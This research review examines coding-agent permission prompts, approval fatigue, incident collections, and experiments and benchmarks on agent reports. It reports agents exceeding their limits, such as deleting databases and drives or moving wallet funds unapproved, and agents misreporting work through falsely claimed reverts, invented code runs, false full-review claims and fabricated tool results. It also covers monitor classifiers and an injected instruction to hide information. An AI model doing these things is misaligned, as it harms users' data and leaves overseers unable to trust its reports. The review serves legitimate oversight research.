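In March 2026 Anthropic had given a lower figure, 93%. Anthropic didn't state in either post how many prompts it counted or over what period, so the difference doesn't prove that people had become less careful. The rate also depends on which actions a tool requires users to approve. Of the tools Zhong and colleagues compared, only Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let an agent change project files without asking by default. A Cursor user who approved 97% of prompts would therefore be approving a different mix of actions from a Claude Code user.

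Suppose that 10 out of every 1,000 approval prompts are for actions that would do serious damage. A careful user might refuse those 10 and another 20 that were only unhelpful. An inattentive user might approve all 10 dangerous ones and refuse 30 unhelpful ones, perhaps because the agent was about to run the wrong test. Both users have an approval rate of 97%. If more than 30 of the 1,000 prompts were dangerous, however, a 97% approval rate would mean that users had approved some of them.

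A researcher would need to know how many dangerous commands each of these two users saw and how many they refused to tell them apart. Experimenters who plant the commands can count both. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions shown in ordinary prompts. In real use, response times would help, because a user who approves a twenty-line script in half a second can't have read it. Separate approval rates for commands that delete things and commands that only read them would also help. Comparing refusal rates for accurate and wrong descriptions would best show whether agents' descriptions mislead people, but somebody would first have to check the descriptions against what the commands did.

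To test auto mode's reviewing model, Anthropic collected 52 cases from its own staff's sessions in which the agent had tried to go further than the user wanted. In some, an employee refused the action, while others were discovered only afterwards. The number in each group would roughly indicate how often Anthropic's engineers caught such actions in time, but Anthropic's post gives only the total.

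Users' own accounts give more direct evidence of habit. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful with experience. They clicked through prompts they recognised and sometimes approved without checking when time was short. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity both name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Anthropic has an interest in promoting its auto mode, which replaces the prompts, but the practitioners had no such motive.

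Users reject plans much more often, 39% of the time. Someone who rejects a plan often just wants a better one, and a plan is easy to change before the work has started, so the rate doesn't show that users find that many plans dangerous. But users who reject so many plans are almost certainly reading at least some of them. A plan is also mostly the agent's own words, so a false statement in a plan is probably more likely to influence the user than one in the short description above a command.

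### Asking less often

Anthropic has responded to approval fatigue mainly by reducing the number of prompts. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code, introduced in October 2025. The operating system confines the agent's commands to the working folder and approved servers, and the user is notified only if a command tries to reach anything else. InfoQ (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. If most of the prompts it removed were harmless, the remaining ones deserve more attention, and users ought to refuse a larger share of them. A separate approval rate for sandboxed sessions would show whether they do.

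Users also choose to see fewer approval prompts. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, users did so more than 40% of the time, according to The Decoder. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something needs correcting.

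That is plausible, but part of the increase in interruptions may be refusals made another way, since users who see no approval prompts have to interrupt the agent to stop an action. The most experienced users are also unusual. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged at least four a day, and may have been readier to trust agents from the start. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reproduced by The Greek Courier, adds that manual approval is the default, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from users changing the settings to suit their preferences. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, possibly because the agent needed less correction or because people were watching it less.

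A user who no longer approves individual commands decides whether to interrupt based on the agent's progress reports and whatever output is on the screen, rather than on its proposed commands. A false progress report can therefore do more damage than it would if the user were still checking each command.

Standing permission can also be much broader than the user intended. By June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can also delete files. If both percentages refer to all active users, as they seem to, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had allowed the agent to do almost anything, though many probably just wanted to stop approving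 test runs.

These rules also make one of Anthropic's safety comparisons hard to interpret. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Some of the harmful actions in the manual-approval sessions may have run under a saved rule rather than being approved at a prompt. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. A model graded the sessions, and the published figures don't show what any prompt said.

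A person at a permission prompt reads the agent's description alongside the command, and the design of Anthropic's auto mode suggests that the description could affect their decision. The model that reviews commands in auto mode sees the commands and what the user wrote. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from it so that the agent "can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". When Anthropic also included the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the reviewing model did worse on the company's test of overeager actions. Anthropic added both at once, so the messages may not have caused the decline, and people may not share the model's weakness.

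Even without the agent's messages, the reviewer missed 17% of the 52 cases, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer took this as consent to forcibly overwrite the code's shared history. Nick Davidov's case raises the same difficulty, because he agreed to have temporary files deleted and lost his family photographs.

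### How the collections choose their cases

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor rely on published reports, so they can record what a user approved only if those reports mention it. The model-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes the deletion and the outage, but not what the agent told Crane or what he had allowed it to do. It mentions "significant data loss", although the entry is dated 27 April, the day after Crane announced that the data was back.

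Researchers have assembled several larger collections. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) documents 547 confirmed safety failures from reports on GitHub, where developers share code and report bugs. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 episodes from the same site in much more detail. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gathers 253 incidents and rebuilds some of them as tests. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), written for the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents harmed an organisation with no attacker involved.

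| Collection | Where the cases come from | What it records about approval |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Published reports, sometimes a single news story | Whatever those reports mention |
| OECD | News coverage, which a model summarises | Nothing in the PocketOS summary |
| Zhong and colleagues | 290 reports of file misuse, 205 of them from GitHub | Automatic approval and uninformative prompts |
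| Al Hasan and Biswas | 16,586 GitHub issues; three models picked 789 and people confirmed 547 | The access the agent had, but often not the user's request |
| Yan | 30 well-documented episodes from a pool of 1,161 GitHub issues | What the user expected, and when they noticed a problem |
| Wang and colleagues | Six rounds of web searches by AI agents | The task, the hazard, the action and the harm |
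| Halamish and Tokarev | 7,246 records from databases, press and forums, which Claude sorted before a manual review | No separate category |

Zhong and colleagues come closest to separating the kinds of permission. User review played a part in 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information, with some reports in both groups. Automatic approval was therefore more than twice as common as poorly informed approval. Not all of the 31 involved a false description. A prompt can accurately show the command `python3 setup.py` without showing what the script will do. The researchers also excluded reports in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action, which may have removed some in which the agent had suggested it.

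Al Hasan and Biswas found that people often omit their prompts from public reports, so they didn't try to infer what users had intended. In one of their examples, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a development dataset, and it chose a database costing $375 a month without any warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill, for something that should have cost about $30. The agent doesn't seem to have said anything false about the price. But if it had mentioned the price when proposing the database, the developer would almost certainly have decided differently, and a progress report in the first month would have saved most of the money.

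In another case, a user told the agent to add code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, then falsely claimed to have changed it back. The claim did not cause the first failure, which had already happened, but it made the problem harder to find.

In one episode that Yan examined, Claude Code's software added a note to a tool's output that wrongly said the user or a code-checking program had changed some files. The note also instructed the model not to tell the user. A subagent treated the note as an attack and checked the files again. If it had obeyed, the user would have received an incomplete report because the model had followed an instruction.

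Yan also found that none of the 30 reports described someone noticing a problem before the action began, and that 16 people noticed only after the damage. The first result is weak evidence about how alert users are, because Yan included an episode only if the agent had done something with real consequences or its controls had changed. These criteria would normally exclude cases where a user spotted a bad proposal and refused it.

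Wang and colleagues treat each report as a claim with five parts: a task, an environment, a hazard in that environment, an action and the resulting harm. The parts don't include the agent's account or the user's approval. For the Replit case, they rebuilt a project whose tests used the live database, and current models wiped the data in about half of the sessions. The models never did so in 15 sessions where the tests used a temporary database. This is good evidence that a shared database is dangerous, but it can't show whether Jason Lemkin would have acted differently if the agent had been truthful.

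Their checking also shows that such collections can be unreliable. Of the 253 records, 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Two contradicted their sources. One of these said an agent had deleted a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster blamed the deletion on human error.

Cyera's figures need particular care. Halamish and Tokarev define the 188 cases in one place as those without an attacker and in another as those that affected corporate production systems. Their three categories add up to 218, which matches neither the 188 nor the 344 cases they say they verified. The collection also covers systems other than coding agents, including stalled robotaxis and a customer service chatbot.

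Many of the collection's examples come from individual bug reports. In one, a user told Claude Code to close a single cryptocurrency position, and the agent moved nearly all of one wallet's balance to another wallet without explicit approval. In another, it deleted much of a Windows drive during a session that the user had left unattended for about 40 minutes. Halamish and Tokarev say that the 65 deletions in the collection came overwhelmingly from coding agents "operating without confirmation gates". If so, few of these users can have approved the specific deletion. But the count doesn't separate cases where the user switched off confirmation from cases where the tool never offered it.

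### The refusals nobody counts

Wang and colleagues found 13 reported incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Research by Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Wider use probably explains some of the increase in reported incidents, and press attention after the Replit deletion may explain more. Without the number of sessions, nobody can tell from these counts whether a typical session has become riskier.

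Reports also favour dramatic losses and people who are willing to describe them in public, and many companies are unwilling. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a survey in which far more firms had seen such behaviour than any public collection could suggest, though some of it was presumably trivial. Developers' disclosures are biased too, because a company that publishes more can look more dangerous. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, for example, takes 21 incidents from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI post. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

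The most important bias in incident collections is that they leave out accidents that an agent's accurate account prevented. If the agent had accurately warned Alexey Grigorev about `terraform destroy`, he probably wouldn't have lost his database and written about it.

Suppose agents propose 100 destructive actions, describing 90 accurately and 10 wrongly. Users refuse 80 of the accurately described actions and approve the other 10, along with all 10 of the wrongly described ones. A collection of the resulting incidents would contain 20 cases, half with an accurate description and half with a false one. A reader might conclude that accuracy made no difference to approval, although users approved one in nine of the accurately described actions and all of the wrongly described ones.

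Developers probably already have many of the missing cases in their logs. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of permission prompts, and some of those refusals must have prevented damage. With users' consent, a developer could sample these refusals and check what each refused command would have done, whether the agent had described it correctly, and what reason the user gave.

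## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch a bad action

Experiments can fill some of the gaps in usage records, because the researcher chooses what each person sees. In the studies so far, explanations have mostly made people more confident in an AI system's work without helping them find its errors. Explanations have helped mainly when they gave people something to check. None of these studies tested shell commands that a developer approves at a terminal, so applying the results there takes some judgement.

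The main danger is overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. A good explanation should reduce overreliance without making people reject correct output, since a user who refused every command would catch all the bad ones but also block the good ones.

### Errors in finished work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent wrote code directly into the file, and participants could read it, run it with their own inputs or question the agent before handing it over. The code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied checks in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only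 basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily dealt with the visible failures, but they couldn't move on until the checks passed.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants tried to check the code beyond the compulsory checks, but in 23 they did only something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In one task, the agent's code for totaling a member's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the example would not necessarily expose that, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

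Experienced developers also rely on generic checks. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and describe developers using test results as guarantees that code is correct.

Dissanayake and colleagues didn't vary what the agent told people, so their study can't show whether its messages contributed to the misses. In a smaller study, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In one run, the agent's log listed three items added to a shopping cart. The participant read the log and believed it, but the cart held only two of the items.

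The same participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent failed to find the child's price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed the estimate, but none of them worked out the right answer. Participants could read a full record of the agent's steps, but many found it long and repetitive.

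### Accurate, incomplete and wrong descriptions

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) is the closest existing test of whether an accurate description helps. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result breaks a stated rule. In the study, 86 Python programmers judged whether assertions written by language models correctly captured what short functions did. Half the assertions were wrong. Some assertions had no comment, and some had a comment that matched them exactly. Other comments left out one of the assertion's conditions, added one it didn't contain, or did both.

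Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the wrong ones as wrong, and were about equally confident in both cases. The gap was widest for a function that returns the items two lists have in common, where 92% recognised the correct assertion as correct and 10% recognised the wrong one as wrong.

The comments didn't improve accuracy, even when they were exact. The odds of a correct judgement were 42% lower with incomplete comments than with exact ones. Participants were right 54% of the time with incomplete comments and 63% with no comment, but the paper treats that difference as only anecdotal. They were more confident with incomplete comments than with none (4.25 versus 3.99 out of 5).

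The finding about incomplete comments needs to be replicated. It comes from one of several comparisons between kinds of comment, its p-value is 0.037, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. They report no similar drop for comments that both added and omitted conditions. One possible reason is that a false claim can contradict the code and alert the reader, while an omission gives the reader nothing to notice. Alexey Grigorev's case would fit that explanation, since the proposal he let through had the same kind of omission.

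People can still approve a bad action when its description is complete and accurate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 participants with no software background supervised a simulated assistant over an imaginary day, in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task. The prompts described all seven accurately, but participants approved about 40% of the overreaching actions.

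Some of the approvals were probably deliberate. Thirty of the 34 people allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Participants approved 66 of the other 204 overreaching actions, or 32%. Twelve people let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. The study can't distinguish people who didn't read the prompt from those who didn't mind the action.

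### Plans that look sensible

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. Three of the agent's plans were flawed. Few of the participants who couldn't edit the plans distrusted the flawed ones (3% to 21%, depending on the plan), although a plan gives the user more to read than a single command does and more chances to notice a mistake. Between 81% and 97% of them trusted each good plan.

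These figures overstate how gullible people were, because the researchers counted anyone who trusted an imperfect plan as wrong. The flawed plan for the credit card task still produced the correct result in 78% of fully automatic runs. The currency task gives better evidence of misplaced trust. The user wanted to make two exchanges, and the plan put both in one step. The system could carry out only one action per step, so the automatic version failed every time. At least 80% of those who couldn't edit the plan trusted it, although a tutorial had explained the limit.

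Letting people edit the plans helped slightly with the currency task but lowered the average quality of the plans, because some people made good plans worse. Letting them approve or correct each action clearly helped on one task, a trip to Japan, where the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Correct results rose from 6% or less to 22% or more when participants could step in, but most still ended up with the wrong trip even though they could compare the itinerary with the request. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old model even then, so its error rates are out of date, though people's willingness to trust a tidy plan may well have changed less.

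### Fluency and expressed confidence

Research on this problem predates coding agents. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice, whether it was right or wrong. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier work in which even incorrect explanations made people rely more on the AI. In 2024, Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on answers that opened with an admission of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but".

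An explanation could make users more likely to accept a command because it reads well, sounds certain, or gives them facts to check. Only the last of these is a good reason to accept the command. Most experiments vary more than one of them at once.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 301 people read a model's explanation of its answer to an exam or trivia question and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The second experiment varied the explanation's length and expressed confidence, with three levels of each. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. When the expressed confidence matched the probability the model had internally assigned to its answer, people became better at telling right answers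 from wrong ones.

Length is an imperfect measure of fluency, because a long explanation may also seem more thorough. Isolating fluency would require presenting the same facts in polished and clumsy prose, which none of these studies did. Most participants also lacked the knowledge to answer the exam questions themselves, so they had to rely on the text, whereas a developer can usually read the command as well as the agent's explanation.

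The benefit of matching wording to the model's confidence adds to the earlier work by showing that hedging can do more than make people cautious about everything. But this benefit depends on the model having some sign that it may be wrong. If Grigorev's agent had not detected that the state file had changed, it could have been confident in its proposal, and wording that matched its confidence would have reassured him.

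### Giving people something to check

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to design explanations that would expose an agent's errors. In their second study, 12 people judged finished runs of Magentic-UI using three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

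The agent might assume, for example, that a family buying a museum membership doesn't want guest passes. Users can check that assumption against what they want without retracing the agent's steps, and two participants used the assumptions to find errors. The flowchart worked less well, partly because a reasonable-looking process led people to accept wrong answers. However, each kind of summary came with different tasks, and only two of the answers for each kind were wrong, so the tasks may explain much of the difference.

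Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built the list into a new display and compared it with the agent's ordinary record in a test with 12 new participants. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary record. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. Participants found errors about 40 seconds faster on average with the new display, though with so few people the difference could be chance. When participants missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record.

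The green ticks on the new display may explain some of that false confidence. The researchers prepared the list by hand but followed the agent's record, so if the agent had wrongly stated that it met a requirement, the display showed a tick. The tick looked like the result of an independent check but only repeated the agent's claim. A permission prompt could mislead people in the same way if the agent itself filled in a field such as "Backup available: yes".

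People did better when they had evidence other than the agent's account. One participant in the Python study noticed that the supplied example didn't test a requirement to ignore capital letters, so they tested it themselves and saw the code fail. Code reviewers can check an agent's description against the diff, which lists the changed lines. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that 1.7% of agents' proposed code changes had descriptions that badly misstated them, and that these took 3.5 times longer to merge. Reviewers may have noticed the mismatches and taken time to resolve them, or messy changes may be both harder to describe and slower to review.

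### From the laboratory to the terminal

The people in these experiments met far more faults than a developer normally would, and most had far longer to look for them.

| Study | People | Share with a fault | Average time on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 with at least basic Python | 4 of 6 tasks | 6 minutes when they missed a silent defect, 11 when they fixed it |
| Kaufman and Murali | 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professional | Half the assertions | About 1.5 to 2 minutes |
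| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | 12 technology workers | Half the answers | Just under 4 minutes |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | 34 non-developers who saw every prompt | 7 of 18 actions | About 8 seconds |

Expertise may help, but the evidence is mixed. In the Python study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with coding agents made no difference. Kaufman and Murali found no sign that programming experience predicted accuracy. Skill may have mattered more in the Python study because participants could run the code, and skilled programmers may be better at deciding what to try.

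Skill at judging code may not carry over to judging commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, not clearly different from 67% of the rest. Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often did so, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavier use of agents didn't seem to explain this second gap.

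Developers who read diffs reported being more careful with destructive commands. That would fit the idea that people decide better when they have something concrete to inspect, but these developers may just be more careful in general. Wu and colleagues also relied on developers' self-reports.

Haste probably makes people more likely to miss mistakes. Programmers who correctly rejected a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted one took 97. In the Python study, people spent longer on the defects they fixed, but some of that time must have gone to making the fix rather than reading carefully. Still, someone who spends only a few seconds on a prompt has no time for the kind of check that found most of the defects.

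None of the studies tested how people respond to a fiftieth approval prompt. The closest evidence is how quickly people relaxed after the agent visibly failed. When the next task contained a silent defect, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people, but a developer who has just approved 49 harmless commands has had much more reassurance than one correct task provides.

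Feedback had a clearer effect. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the Python study and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their first three solutions. They chose better checks rather than checking more often. Practice may account for part of the gain, and one person said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. Developers at work seldom get such feedback until a command has done damage.

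The stakes also differ, since some participants said they took less care because the tasks didn't matter, and people might look harder when their own files are at risk. Even so, the catch rates in these studies are probably too high for routine permission prompts, where dangerous commands are rare and users expect to say yes. The 13.6% that Anthropic found in its test with one dangerous command is probably closer to the rate for those prompts. Plausible text probably raises developers' confidence too, since it did so in people of quite different skill, but nobody has measured how many bad commands it leads developers to approve.

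### The experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would show developers the same dangerous command with a true description, a mistaken one or none. In the invented case of the old build folder that links to a live site's photographs, one group would see the delete command described as "Delete the old build folder, which links to the live photographs", another would see it described as "Delete leftover build output from last year", and the third would see only the command.

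The participants should be working developers with a real task to finish, using a disposable copy of a project so that no real data is at risk. They would stand to lose an hour of their own work from the session, which would give them a reason to care. Most of their prompts would be harmless. In the first two groups, these harmless prompts would have accurate descriptions, as they usually do in practice. In the third, no prompt would have a description, because omitting it only from the dangerous command would warn participants.

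Each person should see only one dangerous command, since catching one might make them suspicious of the next. It would be the fifth prompt for some people and the fiftieth for others, to test whether fatigue makes people depend more on the description. The researchers would record refusals, the time taken and whether the person looked anything up before deciding. They would also include a harmless command with an accurate but alarming description, such as deleting a folder that links to a test copy of the photographs. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether people had understood the true description or were refusing anything that sounded risky.

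Suppose 60% of people refused the command when shown the true description, 14% when shown no description and 8% when shown the mistaken one. The mistaken description would then have led some people to approve a command they would otherwise have stopped, and an accurate one would have prevented much of the damage. If the rates were 15%, 14% and 13%, the description would make little difference, and developers of these tools would do better to work on sandboxes and backups.

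The study needs enough people to detect the smaller difference, 14% versus 8%. For the usual 80% chance of detecting it, the study would need about 430 people in each group, or roughly 1,300 in all. That isn't many more than the 1,053 people in Anthropic's test. A larger study could separate mistaken descriptions that state something false from those that only leave out the important fact.

The results would apply to users who approve specific actions. Tassos M had instead let Antigravity run commands without asking. An equivalent experiment for users like that would vary how the tool describes this mode when they turn it on. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests another version, in which the prompt shows whether the user could undo the action. The tool would have to determine this from the system itself, because an agent can be wrong about recovery, as Replit's was.

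## Tests of how often agents misreport their work

The harm from wrong descriptions also depends on how often agents give them. In 2026, researchers found false or unsupported claims in more than a third of reports from ordinary coding sessions, and misleading reports in more than half the runs of a test based on long file reviews. Most of these tests cover progress reports, so they give only indirect evidence about proposals.

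### Reports from ordinary sessions

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They compared each report with the session that led up to it and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37%. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or didn't establish it, so some of these claims may have been true.

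The researchers also built an automatic detector, and its published error rates imply that about a fifth of the individual claims were unfaithful. The average report contained nearly six checkable claims. If the unfaithful ones had been spread evenly, well over half the reports would have had at least one. They seem to cluster in fewer reports, so a user who finds one unfaithful claim has reason to check the others in the same report.

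Yang and colleagues separately classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, to see what kinds of false claim agents make. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check result was real but came from an older version, and the new one hadn't started yet. Another agent ran a code checker, kept only the output line with the number of files checked, and reported "All clean", although the checker prints the file count even when it finds errors.

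Most of these problems were quick to fix. The median case took three more messages from the user and less than six minutes of recorded agent time, though one in ten took over half an hour. But the sample includes only false claims that somebody noticed, and the most damaging ones may have gone unnoticed.

### Reviews of files the agent never opened

Some false reports describe work that never happened. In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so, and defended the claim when questioned. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, OpenAI blamed training in which graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure.

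The same paper suggests that this didn't solve the problem. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, gave 12 newer models long but feasible review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs, with files that all fitted within each model's context. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. Even by that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agent either claimed to have covered everything or didn't mention the unopened files, although it had been asked how it scoped the review.

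| Model | Runs in which it opened every file | Incomplete runs: falsely claimed a full review | Incomplete runs: left the gap out | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |

A ranking of these models would depend on whether silence counts as badly as a false claim. Grok 4.6 seldom claimed a full review it hadn't done, but it usually left the gap out. Opus 5 always addressed the question and was wrong more often than not. (Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, so its figures come from 40 runs instead of 100.)

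Across all 12 models, agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a full review in 409. More than half of all claims of a full review were therefore false, even if agents made that claim in all 366 runs where they had opened every file. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the faults the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

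Agents opened more files when told to share the work among subagents, but they still falsely claimed that half of the incomplete reviews were complete.

These rates overstate how often agents misreport ordinary work. The researchers designed the tasks to require thorough reading, partly because simpler tasks didn't reliably produce misreporting. They refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made that family look worse. Newer models have also replaced most of those in the table. But the GPT-5.6 models came out after OpenAI had changed its training, and they still gave misleading reports on 94% of their incomplete reviews.

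### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish system cards, which describe a new model's safety tests. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* notes that Anthropic's Claude 5 cards include scores for "false completion claims", and that Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims "without verifying them". In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding sessions.

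A good result on one honesty test may not carry over to another. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was the first model to get a perfect score on a test that supplies faulty data and faulty code for processing it. A model fails if it notices the problem and reports the resulting numbers anyway. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, also judged that honesty had improved, especially in agent work. Yet Opus 5, a later model, falsely claimed a full review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. A model that discloses faults in the material it is given may still not admit to cutting a tedious job short, which is what OverclaimBench tests.

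Anthropic's more capable models have similar faults. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the system card for Claude Mythos 5, describes Anthropic's findings from 886 sessions of internal use. The model sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, the newer GPT-6 Astra was flagged roughly half as often as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. The flags cover misbehaviour in general, so false reports could have fallen by more than half or hardly at all.

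### Tools that fail without an error

An agent can also honestly report something false because it received bad information. Suppose it queries a database for the number of customers, and a connection fault makes the tool return zero with no error message. If the agent accepts the zero, its report that the table is empty will match its records.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents on tools with deliberate faults. Correct recovery ranged from 19% to 68%, and in 6% to 26% of the faulty runs the agent confidently gave a specific result it had never obtained. The fabrication happened when the agent accepted bad data when it first received it, before it retried anything or lost track of the goal. A check at the end of a long session would come late, because the agent might already have built a lot of work on the bad data.

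Agents often give wrong answers even when warned that a result is suspect. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) measured silent failures in 15 real APIs and attached warnings to suspect results. The agents' stated confidence fell and many mentioned the warning, but they usually gave a number anyway, and 70.1% of answers after a warning were wrong. A short instruction allowing the answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%. Apparently the agents had some sign of trouble but assumed they had to give a number. The instruction is easy to add, but the paper found that only enforcement by the harness worked reliably for every model.

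Two other benchmarks test narrower parts of the problem. *ToolFailBench* (2026) tested 19 models for faults such as skipping a necessary tool, ignoring its result or inventing its output, and the best model avoided such faults 86% of the time. Its tasks last a single turn, and the rates may differ for code, according to the paper. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a predetermined failed result for each of 100 tasks and tested only what the model then wrote about it. Models made far fewer reporting errors under a policy that tied their claims to the required evidence, and they still gave useful answers. But all the tasks were impossible to finish, so the test can't show whether the policy makes agents too cautious when their tools work.

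### Confidence in work that failed

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A fresh copy of the same model then read the finished code and estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of its attempts had succeeded. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

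Newer models have overtaken all three, and they could close this gap just by writing better code. For example, a model that gives every attempt a 75% chance of success is badly overconfident if a third of them succeed, but perfectly calibrated if three-quarters do. Either way, its estimates don't show the user which attempts failed.

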